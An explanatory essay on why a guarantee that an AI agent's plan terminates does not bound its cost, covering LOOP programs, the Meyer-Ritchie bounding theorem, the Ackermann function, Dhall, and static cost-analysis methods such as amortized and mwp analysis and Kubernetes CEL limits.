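# Why a plan that is certain to stop can still cost too much, and how its cost can be bounded

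## What does a guarantee that a plan stops tell its reviewer?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database search, an email account or a booking system. Many agents choose each action only after they see the result of the last one. Others work from a plan, which is a program that the agent, or a person acting for it, writes in advance. A reviewer, either a person or another piece of software, can read the plan and approve or reject it before it runs. This early review is useful because tool calls are often hard to undo.

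*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from airline customer service, where the task is to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the booking, works out how many hours ago the customer made it, and cancels if the answer is 24 or less. Otherwise it ends without cancelling. The paper's checking software rejects this plan before it makes any tool calls, because the plan leaves out a check the airline's policy requires, that the passenger has not yet flown any of the flights. The software checks that every tool gets valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck halfway, and that every possible run obeys the policy. None of these checks limits cost. Even the check for getting stuck confirms that a run can reach and leave each stage of the plan, but doesn't limit how many stages a run goes through.

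The cancellation plan makes at most three tool calls, but in a plan with a loop, the number of calls can depend on the input. In the plan language of *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents that keep data between requests, a loop runs its body once for each element of a collection. A plan in that style might go through an inbox and have a model summarise each message. It will stop because the inbox is finite, but a reviewer who has only the plan's text cannot know whether the inbox holds forty messages or forty thousand.

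### Why some languages admit only programs that stop

A total language is a programming language in which every program stops on every input. Python is not total, because a Python loop can run forever. Deciding whether a program stops is called the halting problem, and no tool can solve it for every Python program. To see why, suppose that a program H could read any program and its input and always determine correctly whether the program stops. We could then write a program W that reads a program's text and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. W then loops forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. If W is given its own text, H's output about W is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Turner (2006), in *Church’s Thesis and Functional Programming*, draws the general lesson that a language cannot have full computing power without allowing programs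 that never stop.

A designer who wants certainty therefore has to restrict the language, usually by limiting loops and recursion (functions that call themselves). A loop may run only a number of times fixed when it starts, and a function may call itself only on something smaller than what it received. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995), an early proposal for a simple total language, has a strict version of the recursion rule, which requires each recursive call to be on a component of the function's argument. For example, a factorial function that receives 5 may call itself on 4, then on 3, and must eventually reach 0.

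A total language cannot express some programs that always stop, including its own interpreter. Turner thought the advantages might justify this restriction. A programmer can rely on e − e = 0, because e certainly has a value, and a compiler may evaluate the parts of an expression in any order. He did not list speed as an advantage, and he left open whether the language could express all the efficient algorithms that programmers need, as opposed to all the functions.

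Dhall is a total language for configuration files. *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020), written by the language's own author, concedes that a compact Dhall function can take longer than the age of the universe to evaluate. It attributes the benefits mostly to what the designer had to do to make the language total: rule out accidental infinite loops, adopt a strong type system and forbid arbitrary side effects. These measures help a reviewer but don't provide an estimate of cost.

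### Two readings of "it will finish"

People use "it will finish" for two different statements:

- For every input there is some number of steps after which the program stops.
- Here is a number, known now, that the steps will not exceed.

Let T(x) be the number of steps a plan takes on input x. If the plan is written in a total language, T(x) is guaranteed to be finite for every x, but the guarantee puts no bound on its size. Before the run, the reviewer needs a number B such that T(x) ≤ B for every input x the plan might meet. Such a B can sometimes be derived from the rules of the language, but it can be astronomically large. Running the plan on x and counting the steps is a sure way to find T(x), but the reviewer needs to know how many steps the plan will take before it runs.

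A program that reads a number n and repeats one simple step n times will always stop. But if n has 60 binary digits, n is greater than the age of the universe in seconds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out. At one step per second, the program would run for longer than the universe has existed. At a billion steps per second, it would still need between 18 and 37 years.

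The programmer matklad argues in *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* that in practice there is no difference between a program that never ends and one that ends after a billion years. Anyone who has to guard against endless programs also has to guard against very long ones, and a total language helps only with the endless ones. This seems right about cost, but it goes too far as a judgment of total languages in general, because Turner's simpler proofs hold however long a program runs.

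### Running time and the size of an input

Sixty binary digits fit on one line of a page, while the number they stand for is around a billion billion. Any statement about running time has to be clear about which of the two it means by the size of the input. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, uses the written length. For a number x this is roughly log₂ x, the count of its binary digits. The running time of a program is then a function of length:

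t(k) = the largest T(x) over all inputs x of length k.

Taking the largest value makes this the worst case. A reviewer needs the worst case because the plan's data may not exist yet when the plan comes up for approval. The program that repeats a step n times takes n steps, but each extra binary digit in n doubles the largest possible number of steps, so t(k) grows like 2 to the power k.

Two methods from arithmetic show how much this matters. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the number of divisions it needs is at most five times the base-10 logarithm of the larger one. Trial division looks for a number's factors by dividing it by every smaller number in turn. For a number around a million, Euclid's algorithm needs at most 30 divisions and trial division needs about a million. For a number around a trillion, which has only six more digits, the figures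 are 60 and about a trillion.

Theorists usually drop constant factors as well, so 2k² and 500k² steps count as the same order of growth. That is sensible for comparing algorithms, but a factor of 250 matters a good deal to whoever pays for the run.

### What a plan can use up

A plan uses memory and elapsed time as well as processor steps. If it calls a language model, it also uses tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure what a model reads and writes. It may make paid calls to other services too, and most of this use eventually costs money.

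These resources do not convert into one another at fixed rates. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues of methods for timing software that must meet hard deadlines, notes that the time for a single instruction on a modern processor can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the state left by earlier instructions. A plan might also use only a few thousand processor steps but take two days because it waits for a manager to answer an email. Token use can vary widely as well. According to *TokenCast* (2026), which presents a method for forecasting it, an agent's token use on the same task can differ by more than a factor of ten between runs. Those agents choose their steps as they go. Writing the plan in advance removes some of that variation, but the model can still write a long answer where a short one would do.

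A rule that removes one source of endless running can still leave most of the cost unbounded. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026), which presents a formal system for agent procedures in banks and other regulated firms, forbids any procedure from calling itself, directly or through others. It adds that this rule alone does not bound execution, which requires separate limits on loops, external calls and waiting times.

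### Bounds and caps

A cost bound is an upper limit on a plan's use of a named resource, established before the plan runs. A cap is a limit that the system enforces during the run by stopping the plan when it reaches that limit. For example, matklad's method for making a program in any language stop is a cap that counts the steps and aborts with an error after a billion. Much of its appeal is that it works on programs nobody has analysed.

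If a plan has a bound of $3, the reviewer knows that it can do its whole job for $3 or less. If it has a cap of $3 instead, the reviewer knows that spending will stop at about $3, possibly with the job half done. For example, a plan might cancel a customer's flight reservation and then issue the refund. If it reaches the cap between these steps, the customer loses the flight and doesn't get the refund.

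How closely a system keeps to its budget depends on when it checks the cost. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, includes tests of a gateway that sees the cost of a model call only after the call returns, so it can refuse only the next one. On average, it overshot the limit by the cost of the call that crossed it. *BOSS* (2026), a method for spending a fixed token budget on a reasoning problem, checks before each call. It adds the length of the prompt to the most tokens the model may write in reply, and issues the call only if that total fits in the remaining budget. If 8,500 tokens of a 10,000-token budget are gone, it will refuse a 1,200-token prompt with a reply of up to 500 tokens, because the total could reach 10,200, even if the actual reply would have been only 100 tokens long. The method never exceeds the budget, though this depends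 on having a bound for each call, and it sometimes refuses a call that would have fitted.

### Four tests for a bound

Wilhelm and colleagues judge timing tools by whether their bounds are safe, meaning never below the true worst case, and tight, meaning as little above it as possible. A figure that is not safe is not a bound at all. That excludes the longest time anyone has observed in testing, which most of industry used when they wrote and which generally falls short of the true worst case. For someone who has to approve a plan, a bound should also pass four tests:

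1. The reviewer has it before the run starts.
2. It is in the unit that the reviewer cares about.
3. It is close enough to the true cost to inform the decision.
4. It comes with its assumptions.

On its own, a guarantee that a plan stops gives the reviewer no figure to test. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), which presents a formal language for composing agents, provides one. An agent limited to n steps costs at most n times the price of its most expensive step. If the limit is ten steps and the most expensive step costs four cents, the agent costs at most 40 cents. The reviewer has this figure before the agent runs. In the paper's experiments, no run exceeded its bound, and the bound was two to three times too high for agents that finished early.

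Whether a bound is close enough to the true cost depends on the decision. Few people would refuse a plan because it might cost 40 cents when it will probably cost 15. But if the bound were $40,000 and the true cost $15,000, a reviewer could easily refuse a plan they would have approved had they known the true cost.

The 40-cent bound also assumes that no step costs more than four cents, which requires a current price list and a maximum length for the model's input and output. If the provider raises its prices, or a tool repeats a failed call without reporting it and both calls are charged, the bound is wrong even though the multiplication is correct. Execution-time bounds similarly hold only for particular hardware. A reviewer who sees only the final figure cannot tell that one of these conditions has changed.

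## How long can a program run when it is certain to stop?

In 1967 Albert Meyer of IBM and Dennis Ritchie of Harvard asked a question close to the reviewer's, which was whether someone can look at a program and find an upper limit on its running time. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no method can do this for every program in a language like Python. In *The complexity of loop programs*, they therefore studied a small language in which every program stops, and worked out how long its programs can run. The limits were far too large to help anyone plan a computation, and a ten-line program is enough to show why.

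### Five instructions

A program in this language, LOOP, works on registers, which are storage places that each hold a whole number. The numbers cannot be negative, but there is no limit on their size. There are five kinds of instruction:

- `X = Y` copies the number in Y into X.
- `X = X + 1` adds one to X.
- `X = 0` sets X to zero.
- `LOOP X` opens a block of instructions to repeat.
- `END` closes the block.

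Any register names can take the place of X and Y. When the program reaches `LOOP X`, it reads the number in X and runs the block that many times, even if the block changes X along the way. A three-line program shows why this rule matters:

```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

If X holds 7, the block runs seven times and X ends at 14, so the program doubles X. Without the rule, each pass would add another pass and the program would never end.

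Every LOOP program stops. A stretch of instructions without loops runs once from top to bottom and then stops. If a block always stops, a loop around it also stops, because the loop runs the block a fixed number of times. Applying this reasoning from the innermost blocks outwards shows that the whole program stops, however deeply its loops are nested.

The language has no subtraction and no "if", but a programmer can build both. Meyer and Ritchie subtract one from X like this:

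```
A = 0
LOOP X
  X = A
  A = A + 1
END
```

A counts up from zero and X follows one behind, so if X starts at 10, it ends at 9. Putting these lines inside `LOOP Y` subtracts Y from X, with zero as the lowest result. In a closely related notation, matklad builds comparisons, division and remainders. A choice between a and b becomes a × c + b × (1 − c), where c is 1 for true and 0 for false. Meyer and Ritchie's examples of what LOOP programs can compute include the xth prime number and the xth decimal digit of the sine of ½.

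### What LOOP programs can compute

LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that we can build from zero, the successor function (which adds one) and the projections (which pick out one of several arguments), using two operations. Composition feeds the result of one function into another. Primitive recursion defines a function f from two functions g and h that we already have:

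f(x, 0) = g(x)

f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y))

For example, x × y is primitive recursive because x × 0 = 0 and x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x.

In the lecture notes *A Programming Formalism for PR*, Tourlakis (2002) proves the match in both directions. A program for the two equations computes g(x) and stores it in a register Z. It then loops y times, replacing Z with h(x, i, Z) on each pass, where i counts the passes from zero. In the other direction, a block of a program acts as a rule that turns one list of register values into another. Applying the block to the values after v passes gives the values after v + 1 passes, which is the same pattern as primitive recursion.

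The class of LOOP programs is very large. matklad proves that any program, in any language, has a LOOP equivalent if some primitive recursive function limits its running time. The proof writes one step of the original program as a LOOP block and repeats it as many times as the limit allows. If the original stops early, the remaining passes change nothing. The limit can be 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input n, or far more, and practical algorithms rarely come close to that. Restricting a language to LOOP programs therefore gives up very little computing power, although the code may become awkward, and it excludes hardly any of the programs that would take too long to run.

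### A bound from the text alone

Meyer and Ritchie measure running time by counting assignments, the first three kinds of instruction, and ignore `LOOP` and `END` for simplicity. Adding `T = T + 1` after each assignment makes any LOOP program count its own steps, so the running time is itself a primitive recursive function. But they note that this answer is circular, because it only predicts that the program will run as long as it runs. A proper answer has to use functions whose size people already understand.

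They define a series of functions, each from the one before. f₀(x) is x + 1 if x is 0 or 1, and x + 2 if x is larger. fₙ₊₁(x) is the result of starting from 1 and applying fₙ x times. For example, f₁(3) applies f₀ three times, which gives 2, then 4, then 6. For x above zero, f₁(x) is 2x. Starting from 1 and doubling x times gives 2ˣ, so f₂(x) = 2ˣ. Then f₃(x) is a tower of x 2s, where each 2 above the bottom one is the exponent of the 2 below it.

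| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(x) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| f₁(x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| f₂(x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| f₃(x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 | a number of 19,729 digits |
| f₄(x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos | a tower whose height is f₄(4) |

The bounding theorem connects these functions to the text of a program. Suppose that a program has k instructions, that its loops nest at most n deep, and that the largest number in its registers at the start is m. Then its running time is at most

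fₙ(fₙ(… fₙ(m) …)), with fₙ applied k times.

The doubling program has three instructions and one level of looping, so its bound is f₁ applied three times to X, or 8X. Its true running time is X. A bound eight times too high might still be of some use, but each extra instruction doubles the bound. For a program of twenty instructions with no nested loops, the theorem gives a bound of about a million times X.

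Nesting affects running time much more than program length does. A loop repeats its block up to x times, and fₙ₊₁(x) repeats fₙ x times, so each extra level of nesting corresponds to the next function in the sequence. If a block can at most double the largest number, a loop around it can multiply that number by 2ˣ. A second loop around the first can produce a tower of exponents. Extra instructions at the same depth only apply the same function a few more times, and Meyer and Ritchie show that fₙ₊₁ eventually overtakes any fixed number of applications of fₙ. They also prove that some of this time is unavoidable. For every depth n and every k, a program nested n + 1 deep can compute some function that no LOOP program can compute in time bounded by k applications of fₙ.

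### Ten instructions, worked through

The following program starts with 1 in X and takes its input in Z:

```
 1  LOOP Z
 2    Y = X
 3    X = 0
 4    X = X + 1
 5    LOOP Y
 6      LOOP X
 7        X = X + 1
 8      END
 9    END
10  END
```

Line 1 reads Z, which fixes the number of outer passes. On each pass, line 2 saves the current value of X in Y, and lines 3 and 4 set X back to 1. Line 5 then runs lines 6 to 8, the doubling program from earlier, Y times. Since X starts at 1 and doubles Y times, it ends the pass as 2 to the power of its old value.

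Lines 2 to 4 take three steps in each pass. If X is x at the start of the pass, line 7 then runs once for the first doubling, twice for the second, four times for the third and so on, for a total of 2ˣ − 1 steps. The whole pass takes 2ˣ + 2 steps.

| Outer pass | X before | X after | Steps in this pass | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 28 |
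| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 65,538 | 65,566 |
| 5 | 65,536 | a number of 19,729 digits | about 2 × 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ | about 2 × 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ |

At a billion steps a second, the program finishes in less than a ten-thousandth of a second if Z is 4. If Z is 5, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁹⁷¹⁹ seconds, while the universe is around 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A computer a trillion times faster would still need about 2 × 10¹⁹⁷⁰⁷ seconds.

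A run of the program can take microseconds or outlast the universe, depending on the value of Z, which isn't in the program's text. Testing it with Z set to 1, 2, 3 and 4 wouldn't reveal how long the next run will take, because all four tests finish instantly. Reading the ten harmless-looking lines and finding a valid proof that they stop wouldn't reveal it either. The running time grows because line 6 takes its number of passes from X, the register that earlier passes have enlarged.

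The program has ten instructions and three levels of looping, so the bounding theorem applies f₃ ten times to the largest starting number. When Z is 1, the program takes four steps. The largest starting number is then 1, and the first three applications of f₃ give 2, 4 and 65,536. The fourth gives a tower of 65,536 twos, and six applications remain. The bound is safe but far from tight, in the terms Wilhelm and colleagues use for timing tools.

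The theorem also gives enormous bounds for harmless programs. The full subtraction program has seven instructions and two levels of looping, and it takes 120 steps to subtract 10 from 10. The bound is found by applying f₂ seven times, starting from 10, which gives 1,024, then a number of 309 digits, then five more rounds of exponentials. A reviewer who relied on the theorem would have to reject this program. A cleverer analysis would give it a much lower bound, but Meyer and Ritchie also proved that no procedure can recognise every deeply nested program that runs faster than its nesting would suggest.

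They wrote that LOOP programs are so powerful that "our bounds on running time cannot be of ...". They concluded that a bound of f₇ is probably no better in practice than no bound at all. If nothing smaller than f₇ limits a program's running time, the program "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because for any input above 2 it would outlast the Milky Way. The input 2 is an exception because every function in the series gives 4 there. At 3, f₅ already gives a tower of 65,536 twos, and f₇ is two levels higher in the series.

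A reviewer has this bound before the run starts, and its assumptions are clear. But it is too far above the actual running time to be useful, even for programs that anyone would be happy to run.

### Beyond primitive recursion

LOOP is weak compared with other total languages. Tourlakis gives a short proof that LOOP cannot compute some functions whose computation always finishes. The LOOP programs that take one input can be listed and numbered. Let d(x) be the output of program x on input x, plus one. Computing d always finishes, because every program on the list does. But no program on the list computes d, because d(x) differs from the output of program x on input x.

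The Ackermann function is a more concrete example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ackermann and Péter functions*, the mathematician David Hilbert described it in a 1925 lecture, as part of an attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Wilhelm Ackermann published the proof that it is not primitive recursive in 1928, and Rózsa Péter gave a simpler version in 1935. Most textbooks now use hers:

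- If m is 0, the value of A(m, n) is n + 1.
- If m is above 0 and n is 0, the value is A(m − 1, 1).
- If both are above 0, the value is A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)).

The calculation always ends because each new call either makes m smaller, or leaves m the same and makes n smaller. When m falls, n may jump to a huge value, but n then falls with each call that leaves m the same, and m can fall only a finite number of times.

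A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. A(4, n) is a tower of exponents made of n + 3 twos, minus 3, so A(4, 1) is 65,533 and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The only arithmetic in the definition is adding one, so a program that follows these equations needs a number of steps at least roughly as large as the answer itself.

Raising m by one has much the same effect as adding a level of nesting to a LOOP program. However, a LOOP program's nesting depth is fixed by its text and doesn't depend on the input. If a LOOP program could compute A(n, n), it would have a fixed depth and length, so the bounding theorem would limit its running time and therefore the size of its answer. For large enough n, A(n, n) exceeds any such limit, so no LOOP program can compute it.

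### Total languages that can express it

Some total languages can express the Ackermann function because they allow higher-order functions, which take other functions as arguments or return them. Kurt Gödel's System T, published in 1958, combines higher-order functions with primitive recursion. *System T of Higher-Order Recursion*, a textbook chapter, shows that every System T program terminates and that the language can define the Ackermann function.

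The configuration language Dhall can also compute the Ackermann function. *Ackermann function in Dhall* (Gabriella439) does this with only three definitions, using Dhall's built-in bounded loop, which applies a function a given number of times to a starting value.

1. `increment` adds one to a number.
2. `iterate` takes a function f and a number n, and applies f to 1 a total of n + 1 times.
3. `ackermann` takes a number m and applies `iterate` to `increment` m times.

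With m = 0, the result is `increment` itself, which is A(0, n). With m = 1, the resulting function applies `increment` n + 1 times to 1, giving n + 2. With m = 2, it applies the m = 1 function n + 1 times to 1, giving 2n + 3. Each pass of the outer loop takes a function and returns one that grows faster, so the input m in effect sets the Dhall program's depth of nesting. A LOOP program cannot pass functions from one iteration to the next this way, because its registers hold only numbers.

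In his 1995 paper, Turner treats this extra power as an advantage. He points out that the theorem that Ackermann's function is not primitive recursive does not apply to a language with higher-order functions. Such a language covers every function that the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove to be total. This should reassure a programmer who worries about what a total language leaves out. But it also makes running time harder for a reviewer to limit, because any general limit for the language has to grow faster than the Ackermann function. The functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on were already useless as limits in practice, and none of them grows fast enough to limit running time in this language.

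Dhall's author announced the language on the blog Haskell for all, promising that evaluation always halts but admitting that for some files it would outlast the universe. *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* even offers an Ackermann program to anyone who wants to "foil the interpreter". Hackage's *dhall-1.41.0* lists the package only as "a configuration language guaranteed to terminate", and someone who reads only that line could easily assume that evaluation will be quick.

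According to the announcement, people are also much less likely to write such a file by accident. This is surely true of the Ackermann function. But a program can run for too long well before its running time reaches towers of exponents. Suppose a plan looks for groups of three related messages with three nested loops, each over the same inbox. With 1,000 messages, the innermost block runs a billion times. This mistake is easy to make, and a guarantee of termination doesn't prevent it.

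### Short programs that build enormous values

The ten-line LOOP program runs out of time well before it runs out of memory. Its result for Z = 5 has 19,729 digits, which fit in about eight kilobytes. In a language with a built-in power operator, memory can run out first. A Python loop that replaces x by 2 to the power x reaches the same number on its fifth pass, in a fraction of a second. The result of the sixth pass would take up 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ bits, more than any computer could store.

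A program can run out of memory without using a power operator or even a loop. Bitcoin's scripting language has no loops, and each instruction in a script runs at most once. Early versions had an instruction, OP_CAT, that joined two strings. According to *BIP 347*, a proposal to restore it, Bitcoin's developers removed OP_CAT because a script could use an amount of memory exponential in its own length. The proposal's example starts with one byte and alternates an instruction that copies the value with one that joins the copy to the original. Each pair of instructions doubles the length, so forty pairs produce a value of more than a terabyte.

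The script has only about eighty instructions, so counting them would not have caught this. The problem is how much data each instruction handles. The current rules limit any single value to 520 bytes, so the value would reach 512 bytes after nine doublings and the script would fail on the tenth. According to the proposal, OP_CAT is no longer a danger with this limit in place.

Programmers can reach such lengths in far fewer lines if the language lets them define functions. Suppose the first line defines a function that doubles the length of a list, and each later line defines a function that applies the previous one twice. These functions multiply the length by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, because each factor is the square of the one before. The ninth function multiplies it by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The program contains no loops or recursion, so a termination checker would accept it.

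An agent plan could produce the same growth by accident. Suppose a plan keeps the text of an email thread and adds each reply to the end. If every reply quotes the whole thread so far, the stored text roughly doubles with each reply. A thread that starts at one kilobyte will reach about a gigabyte after twenty replies.

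## Can the cost be worked out from the program text before it runs?

The general way to find a total program's exact running time is to run it, but a reviewer needs an answer before then. Meyer and Ritchie proved that, even for LOOP programs, no method can always tell from the text when the crude bound from loop nesting is far too high. But many real programs are much easier than the worst cases in that proof, and several kinds of analysis find good bounds for them. Some large online services already estimate how much work a request will take from its text before running it.

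### Why no method works for every program

The bounding theorem gives a program whose loops nest n deep a limit built from the function fₙ. Meyer and Ritchie show how far off it can be with this program, where P stands for any block of LOOP code:

```
T = 0
LOOP T
  P
END
```

P never runs, because T is 0, so the whole program takes one step. The theorem still counts every loop inside P. A better method could check for loops over a register that the previous line set to zero, and for similar patterns. The question is whether any method could catch every such pattern.

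Meyer and Ritchie made this precise by asking whether the running time of a program whose loops nest at most n deep is limited by k applications of fₙ₋₁, for some number k. If it is, the program runs as fast as if it had one fewer level of nesting. Their Theorem 6 states that when n is 3 or more, no procedure answers this question correctly for every such program.

The idea of the proof is to hide the halting problem inside a program that certainly stops. Let M be a program for a simple machine that can run forever. We can then write a LOOP program Q, with input N, that works in three stages:

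1. Q simulates the first N steps of M. It sets H to 1 if M has stopped by then, and to 0 if not.
2. Q sets Z to N if H is 1, and to 0 if H is 0.
3. Q runs the ten-line LOOP program that builds a tower of Z twos.

Q always stops, because each stage does. The simulation needs two levels of looping and the tower needs three. If M never stops, Z is always 0 and the tower program does nothing, so some fixed number of applications of f₂ limits Q's running time. If M stops after a million steps, Q builds a tower of N twos for every N from a million upwards, and no fixed number of applications of f₂ can limit the running time. A procedure that could always decide which case applies to Q could also decide whether M stops, and no procedure can do that for every M.

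Meyer and Ritchie add that however many special cases a method covers, there are still infinitely many programs for which it can do no better than the bounding theorem. They also warn against reading too much into this. No compiler can find every possible improvement to a program, but compilers still improve a great deal of code. A cost analysis can get around Theorem 6 in a similar way if it is allowed to answer "no bound found" and every bound it does give is safe. That answer is still useful to a reviewer, because it is a good reason to send the plan back.

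### Counting loops and solving recurrences

The simplest analysis multiplies. Suppose a plan goes through a list of customers and summarises their messages:

```
for each customer            (at most 50)
  look up the customer's record
  for each message in it     (at most 20)
    ask a model to summarise the message
```

Each pass of the outer loop makes one lookup and at most 20 model calls. The plan therefore makes at most 50 lookups and 50 × 20 = 1,000 model calls. Keeping the two counts separate makes sense because lookups and model calls have different prices.

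Multiplying loop counts overestimates the cost when some runs of the inner loop are shorter than others. Suppose a plan compares each message in an inbox of 1,000 with all the earlier ones. The first message has no earlier ones and the last has 999, so multiplying the longest inner loop by 1,000 gives 999,000 comparisons. Adding the actual counts, 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 999, gives the correct total of 499,500.

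Recursive programs need a recurrence, which is an equation that gives the cost for one input size in terms of smaller sizes. Suppose a plan summarises a long document by splitting it in half, summarising each half in the same way, and asking a model to merge the two summaries. A single page takes one call. If S(n) is the number of calls for n pages, and n is a power of two, then

S(1) = 1 and S(n) = 2 × S(n/2) + 1.

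The solution is S(n) = 2n − 1, so a document of 64 pages takes 127 calls. If the agent gets the split wrong, so that one part is everything but the last page and the other is everything but the first, the recurrence becomes S(n) = 2 × S(n − 1) + 1. Its solution is 2ⁿ − 1, which for 64 pages is about 18 billion billion calls. A termination checker would accept both versions, because every recursive call receives fewer pages, but the difference in cost is clear from their recurrences.

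Ben Wegbreit automated this approach for simple Lisp programs in *Mechanical Program Analysis* (1975), and later tools apply it to languages such as Java. Solving the recurrences is usually the hard part, since a program can easily produce one with no simple solution.

### Paying in advance

Analyzing loops one at a time can make the bound too high, because it can miss that the loops share the same work. Suppose 1,000 emails arrive one by one, and a plan makes one pass for each, adding it to a queue. On some passes, the plan also empties the queue by replying to everything in it. A single pass might send nearly 1,000 replies, so multiplying by 1,000 passes gives a bound of about a million. But each email can leave the queue only once, so the plan sends at most 1,000 replies.

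Amortized analysis limits the number of replies using imaginary credits, which computer scientists call potential. Each arriving email adds one credit to the queue, and each reply uses one. The plan can't use a credit that hasn't been added, so it can't send more replies than the number of emails that have arrived.

Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost showed how a computer can find the credits by itself, in *Static Prediction of Heap Space Usage for First-Order Functional Programs* (2003). The standard example is a function that joins two lists:

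- If xs is empty, append(xs, ys) is ys.
- Otherwise it is the first element of xs, followed by append(rest of xs, ys).

The function copies every element of xs and reuses ys as it is. Say that each copy costs one unit of memory. We attach a credits to each element of xs, b credits to each element of ys, and want c credits left on each element of the result, in case a later step needs them. An element of xs has to pay for its copy and leave c credits on it, while an element of ys only has to keep c credits. This gives two conditions:

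a ≥ 1 + c and b ≥ c.

If nothing happens to the result afterwards, c can be 0. The smallest solution is then a = 1 and b = 0, so the cost is at most the length of xs. In append(append(xs, ys), zs), the outer call copies the inner call's result, so each element of that result needs one credit. With c = 1, the smallest solution is a = 2 and b = 1, and the bound is twice the length of xs plus the length of ys. If xs has 100 elements and ys has 50, the bound is 250 units, which is exact because the inner call copies 100 elements and the outer call copies 150.

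Such conditions are linear inequalities, so standard linear programming software finds the smallest credits that satisfy them without anyone having to guess the bound in advance.

Hofmann and Jost's method could find only bounds that grow in proportion to the input. Jan Hoffmann and his colleagues extended it to polynomial bounds in a language called Resource Aware ML, by allowing credits on pairs of elements as well as on single ones. A list of n messages has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. When a program takes the first message off the list, the n − 1 pairs that contained it disappear, and their credits cover comparing it with the other n − 1 messages. For 1,000 messages this gives the exact number of comparisons, 499,500, without a separate step to add them up across the loop.

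The tool finds a bound only if one exists in the family of formulas it searches. Merge sort takes about n × log₂ n comparisons, or around 10,000 for 1,024 items. No polynomial matches that formula, and the closest one that is still an upper bound grows like n². Assigning one credit to each pair of items would give a bound of 523,776, about fifty times too high.

### How fast can the numbers grow?

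Huge register values make LOOP programs slow, as the ten-line program showed. If every value stays below some polynomial in the inputs, each loop repeats at most a polynomial number of times, so the whole program takes at most a polynomial number of steps. Neil Jones and Lars Kristiansen based an analysis on this idea in *A Flow Calculus of mwp-Bounds for Complexity Analysis* (2009).

The analysis tracks how the final value of each variable depends on the starting value of every other variable. The letters m, w and p are grades of dependence. An m means that the starting value counts at most as one of several candidates for a maximum, as when a program copies it. The other two letters allow polynomial growth, with p the less restricted. The grades for one instruction form a table, and combining two tables gives the grades for two instructions in a row. Loops are where the danger lies, because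 any growth in one pass can feed the next. Here is a safe one:

```
LOOP N
  X = X + Y
END
```

X ends at its starting value plus N × Y, a polynomial. If the middle line were `X = X + X`, X would double on every pass and end at 2ᴺ times its starting value. The analysis accepts the first loop and rejects the second because a variable in a loop may not depend on its own earlier value more strongly than m.

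The same rule catches cases that a reviewer reading one line at a time could easily miss. Suppose the body of the loop has two lines, `X = X + Y` and `Y = Y + X`. Neither line adds a variable to itself, but X feeds into Y and Y feeds into X, so each feeds into itself on the next pass. If both start at 1, Y is about 6 × 10¹⁶ after forty passes.

In *Linear, Polynomial or Exponential?* (2008), Amir Ben-Amram, Jones and Kristiansen gave a fast procedure that always decides correctly whether the values in a program grow polynomially, provided the program is written in a restricted loop language. This doesn't contradict Theorem 6, because the language has no tests. Where an ordinary program chooses between two branches by looking at its data, a program in this language may take either, and its loops may stop early. Such a program can't simulate another machine faithfully, so the halting problem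 can't be encoded in it. A real program has to be simplified before the procedure applies, and the values in the simplified version may grow faster than those in the original.

A tool called pymwp, by Clément Aubert and colleagues, applies the mwp analysis to programs in a subset of C. A reviewer can use a result such as "polynomial" as a filter, which would reject the tower program and the doubling loop. But the result doesn't show how much work a program will take, since n² and n²⁰ are both polynomials, and for an inbox of 1,000 messages n²⁰ is 10⁶⁰.

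### Timing code for a real processor

Engineers who build brakes and flight controls need a bound in seconds or processor cycles. The tools that Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed usually find one in three stages. First, a flow analysis determines how many times each loop can repeat and which paths through the code are possible, often with help from programmers' notes. A model of the processor then gives a maximum time for each short block of code, allowing for what the memory cache might contain. Finally, an optimisation program finds the slowest path consistent with the flow analysis.

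Suppose some code takes 40 cycles to set up and then runs a loop at most 16 times. Each pass takes 30 cycles on the normal branch or 90 on the error branch. If nothing else is known, every pass might take the error branch, so the bound is 40 + 16 × 90 = 1,480 cycles. If someone supplies the fact that the data can trigger the error branch only once, the bound drops by more than half, to 40 + 90 + 15 × 30 = 580 cycles, with no change to the code or the processor.

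These bounds take a lot of work, because somebody has to build a detailed model of each processor.

### Rules in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software across many machines. Its users can define new kinds of object and attach rules that every such object must satisfy, for example that one number is never larger than another. They write the rules in the Common Expression Language, or CEL, a small language in which each program is a single expression and always stops. The central server evaluates the rules, so one slow rule could delay everyone else's requests. The design proposal for these rules, *KEP-2876* by jpbetz, cici37 and colleagues, lists the feature as stable from version 1.29.

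Kubernetes measures cost in units that represent processor work but don't depend on the hardware or how busy it is. A comparison counts as 1 unit, and writing out a list counts as at least 40. For matching a text against a search pattern, the count is roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text. When someone submits a definition, the server adds up the worst case for each rule and rejects the definition if the result is too high.

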